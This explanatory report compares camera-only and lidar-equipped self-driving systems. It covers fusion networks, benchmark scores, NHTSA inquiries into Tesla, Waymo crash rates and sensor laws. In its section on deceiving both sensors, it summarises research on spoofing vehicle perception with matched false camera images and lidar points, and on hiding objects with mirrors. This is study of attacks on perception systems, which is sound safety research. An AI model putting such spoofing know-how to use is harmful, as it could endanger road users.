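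Shared causes of failure, such as heavy fog, remove much of this benefit. If the two systems miss together in 0.5 percent of cases, the second sensor only halves the misses, as the last column shows. Better sensors would not help much unless they also reduced these shared failures. Even if each system alone missed only 0.6 percent of obstacles, the car would still miss the 0.5 percent that both miss. A second sensor therefore helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first, which is why lidar helps more with a painted wall than another camera of the same kind would.

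### Applying the rules to a painted wall and a phantom

Neither braking rule handles both illusions correctly:

| | Painted wall | Phantom pedestrian on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras detect | Open road | A pedestrian |
| Lidar detects | A solid surface | Empty space |
| Brake if either detects an obstacle | Stops correctly | Brakes for nothing |
| Brake only if both detect it | Hits the wall | Keeps driving correctly |
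| Let lidar decide what is solid | Stops correctly | Keeps driving correctly |

The last rule works because laser pulses return early from the painted wall but pass through the phantom to the road behind it. The cameras would still identify objects and read signs and traffic lights. The radar-equipped Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian in 2020 seems to have followed something closer to the either-sensor rule.

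Letting lidar decide is less safe when no pulse comes back, as may happen with a dark car far away. Lidar should overrule a camera only if its pulses have clearly passed through the space where the camera reports an object and hit something beyond. Even this test can fail with a mirror. Yahia and colleagues used one to hide a traffic cone from the lidar, which recorded road in its place. Spray causes the opposite mistake, because lidar can detect it as a solid object although a car can drive through it.

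A car may also have a good reason to stop or turn around when nothing solid blocks its path. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with clear lanes around it. A vision-language model in Waymo's software can recognize the danger from camera data and prompt the car to take another route. In that case the car should act on the camera evidence, even though the lidar measurements are correct.

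### How a network learns to weigh the sensors

Engineers now usually train a network to combine the sensors instead of writing such rules by hand. What the network can learn depends on how early it combines the data. Beuck (2026), in *CLOCs-R*, describes a late method, CLOCs, in which a camera detector and a lidar detector first produce separate lists of objects. A small network then compares overlapping detections, using their confidence and distance, and rescores the lidar detector's list. It can't recover an object missing from that list, however clear the object is in the image.

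Many newer networks combine camera and lidar data before detecting objects. BEVFusion, a widely used design, converts both into numerical features on a shared overhead map of the area around the car. The network can then combine weak evidence from both sensors to detect an object. Waymo also merges its sensor data early and designed its own chip for the task, as ServeTheHome (2026) reports from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design.

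*MambaFusion*, by Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Qualcomm, shows how a network can weigh the sensors separately for each place. It divides the map into half-meter squares. For each square, a small network considers the number of lidar points, the uncertainty of the camera's depth, whether something blocks the view, how well the camera views agree, and the distance from the car. It produces a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, that shifts the weight toward cameras or lidar:

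camera weight = gate / camera uncertainty²

lidar weight = (1 − gate) / lidar uncertainty²

The network estimates both uncertainties itself and scales the weights so that they add up to one. If the gate is 0.5 and the camera uncertainty is four times the lidar uncertainty, lidar gets 94 percent of the weight. During training, the researchers sometimes removed one sensor's data so that the network would not depend entirely on either one.

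Some systems choose between sensors separately for each object. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes a network with a camera branch, a lidar branch and a combined branch. The network might use the camera branch for a distant pedestrian with few lidar points and the lidar branch for a nearby car. The researchers trained it on deliberately degraded data, where the right choice was the branch whose sensor still worked.

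That training may not carry over to illusions. A network can learn that a dark or blurred image is unreliable, but a painted wall produces a sharp image. The dense lidar points on the wall might still lead the network to give lidar more weight, though neither study tested this. A network would probably need training examples with clear but misleading images to learn to do this reliably.

### Camera-only, lidar-only and fused detection

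In tests on ordinary driving data, networks that combined cameras and lidar detected objects better than those using either sensor alone. Zhao and colleagues compared published networks on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, by mean average precision. This score, from 0 to 100, rises as a network finds more real objects and falls as it reports false ones. Camera-only networks scored 36 to 42, lidar-only networks 53 to 66, and networks using both 67 to 73.

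The camera-only networks in that comparison are several years old and do not use video, so the gap is probably smaller now. On Argoverse 2, another set of recordings, Narayanan and colleagues list the camera-only network Far3D at 31.6, ahead of three of the five lidar-only networks. The best results still came from networks that used both sensors, including their own, which scored 51.2.

Narayanan and colleagues also broke down the nuScenes results by distance. The lidar-only network here is the lidar part of BEVFusion:

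| Distance from the car | Lidar only | BEVFusion, cameras and lidar | MambaFusion, cameras and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 m | 77.1 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| 20 to 30 m | 60.4 | 64.6 | 68.5 |
| Over 30 m | 43.2 | 50.5 | 56.0 |

Adding cameras to lidar made little difference close to the car but helped considerably at longer distances, where an object has few lidar points but still covers many pixels. *DepthFusion* (2025), which weights each sensor according to distance, tested this by removing every lidar point beyond 40 m. In the long-range test, its score fell only from 33.6 to 31.2, while BEVFusion's fell from 20.4 to 16.9.

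None of these scores shows how well a Tesla or a Waymo would do. The nuScenes cars had a lidar with 32 scan lines and cameras of about 1.4 megapixels, compared with 5 megapixels for the cameras on a Tesla. The test counts objects only up to 50 m away, while a car at 70 mph needs about 97 m to stop. It covers ten kinds of object, including cars, pedestrians and traffic cones, but not walls, so a car whose network scored perfectly could still hit a painted wall.

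### When one sensor fails

A fused network can do worse than a single sensor, which is the strongest evidence for Musk's view. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, took away or corrupted sensor data from nuScenes and measured the scores. They also tested an improved version of BEVFusion, called Grace-BEV:

| Condition | Camera only (DETR3D) | Lidar only (CenterPoint) | BEVFusion | BEVFusion with Grace-BEV |
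|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors working | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| All lidar data lost | 34.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| All camera data lost | 0.0 | 56.3 | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Lidar points missing from about half the objects | 34.3 | 23.4 | 34.3 | 59.9 |
| Darkest simulated night | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| Heaviest simulated fog | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Second-heaviest simulated snow | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.0 | 12.1 |

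When the lidar data disappeared, ordinary BEVFusion detected essentially nothing, although its cameras were working perfectly. It had learned to rely so heavily on lidar that it could not use the images alone. When about half the objects lost their lidar points, its score also fell by about half. It apparently ignored objects that were still clear in the images, much as a car would under the rule of braking only if both sensors agree.

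Grace-BEV fixed most of this by adding a second path for the camera data that does not use lidar. It trained that path first, then trained the whole network with one sensor missing in half the examples. With no lidar data, the network scored 32.8, about the same as the camera path alone (32.6). A well-designed fused system can therefore fall back to camera-only performance when lidar fails. Hiding sensors from ordinary BEVFusion during training raised its score without lidar only to 12.1 and reduced the model's normal score to 56.1.

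Snow was harder because it corrupted the data from both sensors and added false lidar points. In the second-heaviest snow, ordinary BEVFusion did worse than the lidar-only network. But this result depends heavily on how researchers simulate the snow. In a different simulation reported by Narayanan and colleagues, BEVFusion scored 62.8 and the same lidar-only design scored 55.9. The simulated nights also put the camera-only network at a disadvantage, since it had no special training for them, while a company like Tesla trains on real night driving.

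A system can detect a missing sensor more easily than plausible but false sensor data, so Grace-BEV's good result with missing lidar does not show that it would reject a convincing ghost object.

Sensors can also disagree when both measure accurately but the software has their positions slightly wrong. Heat and vibration can turn a camera by half a degree or more over time, according to research cited by Narayanan and colleagues. Half a degree moves an object 50 m away by about 44 cm, enough to separate a pedestrian's image from the matching lidar points. Timing differences between sensors cause similar errors, since a car at 40 mph travels about 1.8 m in a tenth of a second. *MambaFusion* includes a step that estimates and corrects such misalignment. Turning the cameras by one degree and moving them by 10 cm reduced an overall detection score by 5.3 points without this step and 3.2 points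 with it.

### Radar as a cheaper second sensor

Radar usually costs less than lidar, and some of its failures differ from a camera's. But *Horizon3D* (2026), which combines radar with cameras for long-range detection, notes that radar data are much sparser and noisier than lidar data. Methods that use precise lidar shapes to find objects are therefore hard to adapt to radar.

Radar would probably help more with painted walls than with phantoms. A strong echo from a brick wall is good evidence that the road is blocked, even if the wall is painted to look like open road, but a missing echo is only weak evidence that an apparent pedestrian is just an image.

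### Deceiving both sensors

Estimates of how much redundancy reduces errors assume that nobody is trying to make the sensors fail together. In *SoK*, their September 2025 review of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues point out that when software combines readings from several sensors, a false reading gets through only if it outweighs the correct ones. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who can deceive only one sensor.

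But later stages of the software can make an error worse. Although it is hard to create a false car close to a modern lidar, a more distant one may be enough to mislead the software if it seems to be moving. Tracking software can keep the false car in memory through frames in which the deception fails, and prediction software may then calculate that it will cross the self-driving car's path. The review identifies 12 such attack routes that earlier research had overlooked, and the team tried several in small experiments. The analysis is qualitative and does not estimate how often they would succeed on the road. It also leaves out end-to-end driving networks, the design Tesla uses.

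In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026), Khan and Hasan tested what happens when cameras and lidar receive matching false evidence. They added a false car or pedestrian 20 to 40 m ahead in 400 scenes from the KITTI driving recordings. Each false object consisted of a picture in the camera image and a cluster of lidar points at the matching position. They counted a detection as a success if the software identified the right kind of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5.

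The false objects succeeded in 342 of the 400 scenes, or 85.5 percent. False cars succeeded 88 percent of the time and false pedestrians 83 percent. The experiment was digital, with no projector, laser or moving vehicle, so these percentages apply only if an attacker has already deceived both sensors. If each physical deception worked half the time, independently, the overall success rate would be about 21 percent. The published rates also cover only the two deceptions together, so they don't show how much the false picture added to the effect of the false lidar points.

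To fool both sensors on a road, an attacker would need an infrared projector for the cameras and separate equipment for the lidar. The two false signals would have to match in position and arrive within tens of milliseconds of each other while the car moved. An ordinary mirror, however, can give stereo cameras and lidar the same false distance.

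## Do illusions matter for safety on real roads?

Drivers don't encounter walls painted to look like open road, so a car could fail every test that uses one and never crash as a result. Supporters of the tests can reply that the wall represents a wider class of hazards, solid objects that don't look like obstacles. A pale trailer or a fallen refrigerator may not resemble anything in a network's training images, but it still reflects lidar pulses.

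Crash records include cars that hit solid objects in clear view, as we would expect if this reply is right, but few of those crashes involved illusions.

### Trailers, fire trucks and the moon

In the best-known case, a May 2016 crash in Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer at 74 mph. The cameras had missed the trailer against the bright sky. The car also had radar, but Musk said at the time that its software ignored anything resembling an overhead road sign, to avoid braking unnecessarily. The software may therefore have discarded a radar echo from the trailer.

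NHTSA closed its inquiry into the crash in January 2017 without finding a defect. It said that emergency braking systems at the time were built to prevent rear-end collisions and could not handle a trailer crossing the road. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the car's driver for relying too much on the automation.

This gap in the system's abilities probably mattered as much as the degraded image. The similar Florida crash in March 2019 supports that view, because Tesla had by then replaced the earlier camera system with its own and the car still did not brake. A roof-mounted lidar would very likely have recorded a pale trailer as a sheet of points across the road, but the beams from one mounted in the bumper might have passed underneath it.

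Crashes into parked emergency vehicles are more common. NHTSA began investigating them in August 2021, starting with 11 crashes. Most happened after dark, at scenes with flashing lights, flares or lit arrow boards. Flashing lights can degrade a camera image. In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu found that the confidence scores of several object detectors rose and fell with the flashes, sometimes dropping too low for the software to report a vehicle.

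That explanation is incomplete, because a driver watching the road would have had time to act. In the cases with video, NHTSA found that the scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. When it closed the wider Autopilot inquiry, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision.

The clearest accidental illusions have been harmless. In 2021 one Tesla owner filmed a car that repeatedly mistook a low yellow moon for a traffic light, and another filmed a display filling with traffic lights because the truck ahead was carrying them. The images were sharp, but the software misread them. Lidar would receive no echo from the moon. It would detect the lights on the truck as solid objects, so a map of real traffic lights would be more useful in that case. No official report seems to attribute a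 crash to a picture on a vehicle or a billboard.

Cars with lidar have also hit things in plain view. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix struck the same pickup truck minutes apart as a tow truck pulled it backward at an odd angle. Waymo told NHTSA that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The company recalled its fleet in 2024 after a car hit a telephone pole, and in 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

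| Case | Sensors | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| White trailers, 2016 and 2019 | Cameras and radar | Low contrast, and software not built for crossing trailers |
| Parked emergency vehicles | Cameras, many with radar | Degraded image in some cases, poor supervision in many |
| Moon, and a load of traffic lights | Cameras | Illusion |
| Towed pickup, 2023 | Cameras, lidar and radar | Wrong prediction of movement |
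| Telephone pole, gates and chains | Cameras, lidar and radar | Software did not treat a solid object as a serious obstacle |

The wider class of hazards is therefore real, but the painted wall is an unusual example. It presents the camera with a clear picture of open road, whereas most of these cars had either a weak image or adequate measurements that the software handled badly. Lidar helps a good deal when the image is weak, but much less when the software mishandles adequate measurements.

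### Braking for nothing

Accidental illusions may be far more common among false obstacles. For example, a car that brakes for a dark shadow on a sunny road has misread a clear image.

On February 16, 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into sudden slowdowns in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Drivers call these slowdowns phantom braking, whether or not a picture is involved. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints at the opening, but the document closing the inquiry lists 314. By May 4, the agency had 758 complaints, according to its letter to Tesla (NHTSA, 2022).

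NHTSA closed the inquiry on June 29, 2026, without requiring Tesla to do anything. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to NHTSA and 25,731 to Tesla. Without duplicates, there were 25,900 reports from all sources, in a population of 695,000 cars. If each report came from a different car, that is nearly 4 percent of the cars. NHTSA identified no collisions.

In a typical complaint, a car traveling at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

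A rough calculation shows why nobody hit the slowing cars. If a car loses 15 mph over two seconds while the vehicle behind keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by about 7 m, and then by another 7 m each second until someone reacts. At 70 mph, a driver two seconds behind has a gap of about 63 m. A driver half a second behind has 16 m and would have to react within about three and a half seconds after the car ahead starts to slow. The risk is small for most drivers but not for tailgaters or heavy trucks.

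The timing of the complaints suggests that removing radar contributed to the problem. Tesla began selling these models without radar in May 2021, and complaints began rising that November, reaching 99 by the end of the year. NHTSA found that Tesla's own complaint and field data partly matched the change to cameras alone. But complaints also rose around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and several news reports, all of which would have prompted drivers to write in. Nearly two-thirds of the complaints to NHTSA had arrived by May 2022.

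Some cars from the 2021 model year left the factory with radar and some without, so comparing them could have tested the explanation fairly directly, but NHTSA did not publish such a comparison. A comparison would cover only the period before Tesla switched off the radar in its older cars.

Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that were meant to reduce false braking, and it did not put radar back into these cars. The regulator received 45 reports of it in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Some owners had no doubt stopped reporting it, but a fall that large suggests that better software can remove most false braking from a camera-only car.

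It could also have come with slower braking for real dark objects. Public data don't show whether this happened, and NHTSA said that closing the inquiry did not mean it had found the cars free of defects.

A car that stops completely is much more dangerous than one that slows by 15 mph. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. The cars may have stopped for a false obstacle or for something unrelated to perception, such as a driver who did not respond to warnings.

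### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's largest open inquiry into Tesla's cameras concerns degraded images, not illusions. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four reported crashes of cars using FSD in poor visibility. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the stage before it may seek a recall. NHTSA estimates the inquiry covers 3,203,754 vehicles, including every model Tesla has sold with FSD since 2016. The agency lists nine crashes, including one that killed a person and another that caused an injury.

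NHTSA suspects a defect in the software that Tesla added when it moved to cameras alone in 2021. This software is meant to detect when the camera image has become too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognize common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The software therefore seems to miss even the usual signs of a poor image, which an illusion does not produce.

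The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024. The next day the company began work on an update to the detection software. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

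Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is a small number, but nobody can calculate a rate without the miles driven on FSD in poor visibility, which NHTSA had not published. The true count is probably higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to underreporting.

On July 2 the agency sent Tesla 24 detailed requests, set out in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, and sets aside ordinary rain and darkness where wipers and headlights can deal with them. Several requests go to the heart of the argument about sensors:

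- How far away can the system detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare?
- How does "direct photon counting" work, and which cars have it? Tesla said in April 2025 that this way of processing camera data overcame glare.
- What has Tesla changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and did those changes make the system miss more real hazards?
- Why did a 2024 update turn the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime?

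NHTSA also asked whether Tesla stands by a series of public statements, among them Musk's that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions."

The fourth request, which attracted the most attention, was for every email, test record and technical report connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had given NHTSA the document during the earlier stage of the inquiry, and the agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla thought radar was preventing crashes that cameras would not. The document is not public, so readers can't check which radar or software the writer meant, or what evidence the writer had.

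Tesla's answers were due on August 12. A week earlier, the company asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and false braking. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to September 23. No public answer about "Radar Saves Us" seems to have appeared by early December. Tesla may still have met the deadline, because it can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential. It did so for an entire response in the same inquiry in August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

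These crashes are the strongest evidence from public roads for adding a second kind of sensor. Radar might be enough, since a vehicle ahead is a large metal target. Lidar would help against glare but less in thick fog. Rober's fog and rain tests also supported adding a second sensor.

### What the crash rates measure

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety record of any robotaxi company. On September 24, 2026, it announced that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through the end of June. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

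The full rates go up to March 2026 and cover 220.6 million miles. All of them count crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo, or in the human-driven car | 0.06 | 1.11 |

The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most, and they exclude freeways. Waymo raised the injury benchmark because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.7 and the reduction would still be about 73 percent. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and none of the five cities gets significant snow. According to Quartz, the cars also stay on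 urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

Waymo also breaks its crashes down by type, which is more useful for the question of illusions:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle only | 60 | 2 |
| At intersections, between vehicles | 340 | 13 |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 |
| Front-to-rear, between vehicles | 139 | 73 |

Crashes into walls, poles and other fixed objects belong to the first kind, of which Waymo has had almost none with injuries. Any lidar errors caused by mirrors and dark surfaces have therefore not led to many serious collisions with solid objects. The smallest improvement is in front-to-rear crashes. Unnecessary braking would cause these crashes, but so would inattentive drivers following a Waymo, and the totals do not separate the two causes.

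No rate on the same definitions seems to exist for Tesla's driverless service. The totals that Tesla announced between July and December measure distance and not safety, but Waymo's figures give an idea of how many injury crashes each should have produced:

| Miles driven | Injury crashes at the human benchmark | Injury crashes at Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 380,000 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 million | 3.9 | 0.7 |
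| 10 million | 39 | 7 |

By 10 million miles, the difference between the two columns is obvious. If all those miles were unsupervised, Tesla now has enough data to show whether its taxis cause fewer injuries than human drivers do, and would only have to publish the crashes in a form that others can check. It would still be too early to judge serious injuries, since only about two would be expected over that distance at the human benchmark rate.

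A fair comparison would also need both companies to make similar crash information public. Both must report crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo publishes a list that links each crash in its analysis to the federal report. Tesla treats much of the same information as a trade secret. In April 2026 a federal judge agreed that Tesla's crash descriptions and its hardware and software versions are confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge was not persuaded that Tesla could withhold data on the conditions its systems are designed to handle.

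*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more deaths in federal records, but the crash descriptions are redacted. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a car misread a clear image, lost its view in glare or did something unrelated to its sensors.

Even perfect reporting would not isolate the effect of lidar, because the companies also differ in their routes, maps and software. A human supervises most miles driven on FSD, preventing some crashes but perhaps causing others by relying on the system too much. Some faults are unrelated to perception, so lidar would not fix them. For example, in October NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet it put at about 1,000 cars, speed in school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)).

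### The same hazards for many makes

Tests that put many cars through the same hazards avoid some of these problems. In July 2025 the Chinese car site Dongchedi closed a stretch of highway and ran 36 cars with driver assistance through six dangerous situations, including a construction site and a crashed vehicle at night. The camera-only Tesla Model 3 and Model X did best, each passing five. The Aito M9, which has lidar and Huawei's driving software, passed about half.

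This test is the best public evidence against the idea that a car with lidar will always handle hazards better. The Teslas beat cars that had more sensors, and Musk pointed out that they did so without local training data, because Chinese law restricts its export. But if each car met each hazard only once, five passes against three is weak evidence of a difference. If two equally good cars passed eight of 12 runs between them, the split would be at least that uneven more than half the time. The test also has little bearing on painted roads, because none of its hazards was a visual illusion.

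A smaller American test, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in January 2025, examined something closer to an accidental illusion. It measured emergency braking in three cars at night, using a pedestrian dummy that sometimes wore reflective strips like those on a road worker's jacket. These strips make a person easier for human drivers to notice. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent, and the Honda did not slow at all when the dummy wore the strips. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one.

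The Honda and Mazda use a camera and radar, while the Subaru uses a stereo pair of cameras and no radar for this task. Stereo works without prior knowledge of what an object is, which may explain why the Subaru coped with a figure whose bright stripes broke up its outline. But the three systems also run different software, which could account for the difference. In one respect, this result matters more than one from a painted wall, because people wear these strips on real roads every night so that cars will not hit them.

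### Rules on sensors and rules on performance

New Jersey's Senate Bill 1677 would require every fully driverless car in the state to have cameras and two other ways of sensing the road, which in practice means lidar and radar. A Senate committee adopted the current text on May 11, 2026. The bill would keep Tesla's taxis out of New Jersey unless the company changed their hardware, according to The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors*. A nearly identical bill was pending in New York. No US state had such a requirement when the article was published.

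The bill's main sponsor, state senator Andrew Zwicker, is a physicist. "This is not anti-Tesla," he told The Verge, as quoted by InsideEVs. He had ridden in a Waymo in Phoenix and liked the idea of robotaxis, but considered a camera-only system too limited. Because the bill applies to fully driverless cars, Tesla could keep selling FSD as driver assistance.

European rules specify what a car must do and let the manufacturer choose the sensors. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, requires a manufacturer to show that its system can detect what it needs to in the conditions it is designed for. The Dutch vehicle authority has approved Tesla's camera-only system, so lidar is evidently not required. Popa reports that the Dutch file is sealed, so the public cannot check the evidence, as in the United States. China's industry ministry took a similar approach in September 2025 with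 a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, which relies on tests and driver monitoring and does not require lidar.

US federal rules on emergency braking, issued in 2024, set performance tests in which cars must brake for vehicles and pedestrians, by day and in the dark. The cars must not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or when driving between two parked cars, so a manufacturer can't pass the tests by making its cars stop for everything.

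A sensor requirement is easy to check, but it does not guarantee that the software uses the sensor well. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian in 2020, for example, had radar. A performance test measures how the car responds, but only to hazards its designers thought to include. Sunset glare and road workers' reflective jackets were not obvious choices until cars had trouble with them. The newer Teslas that stopped for Kyle Paul's wall would pass a painted-wall test but violate New Jersey's proposed law, while a car with poorly programmed lidar could comply with the law and still hit the wall.
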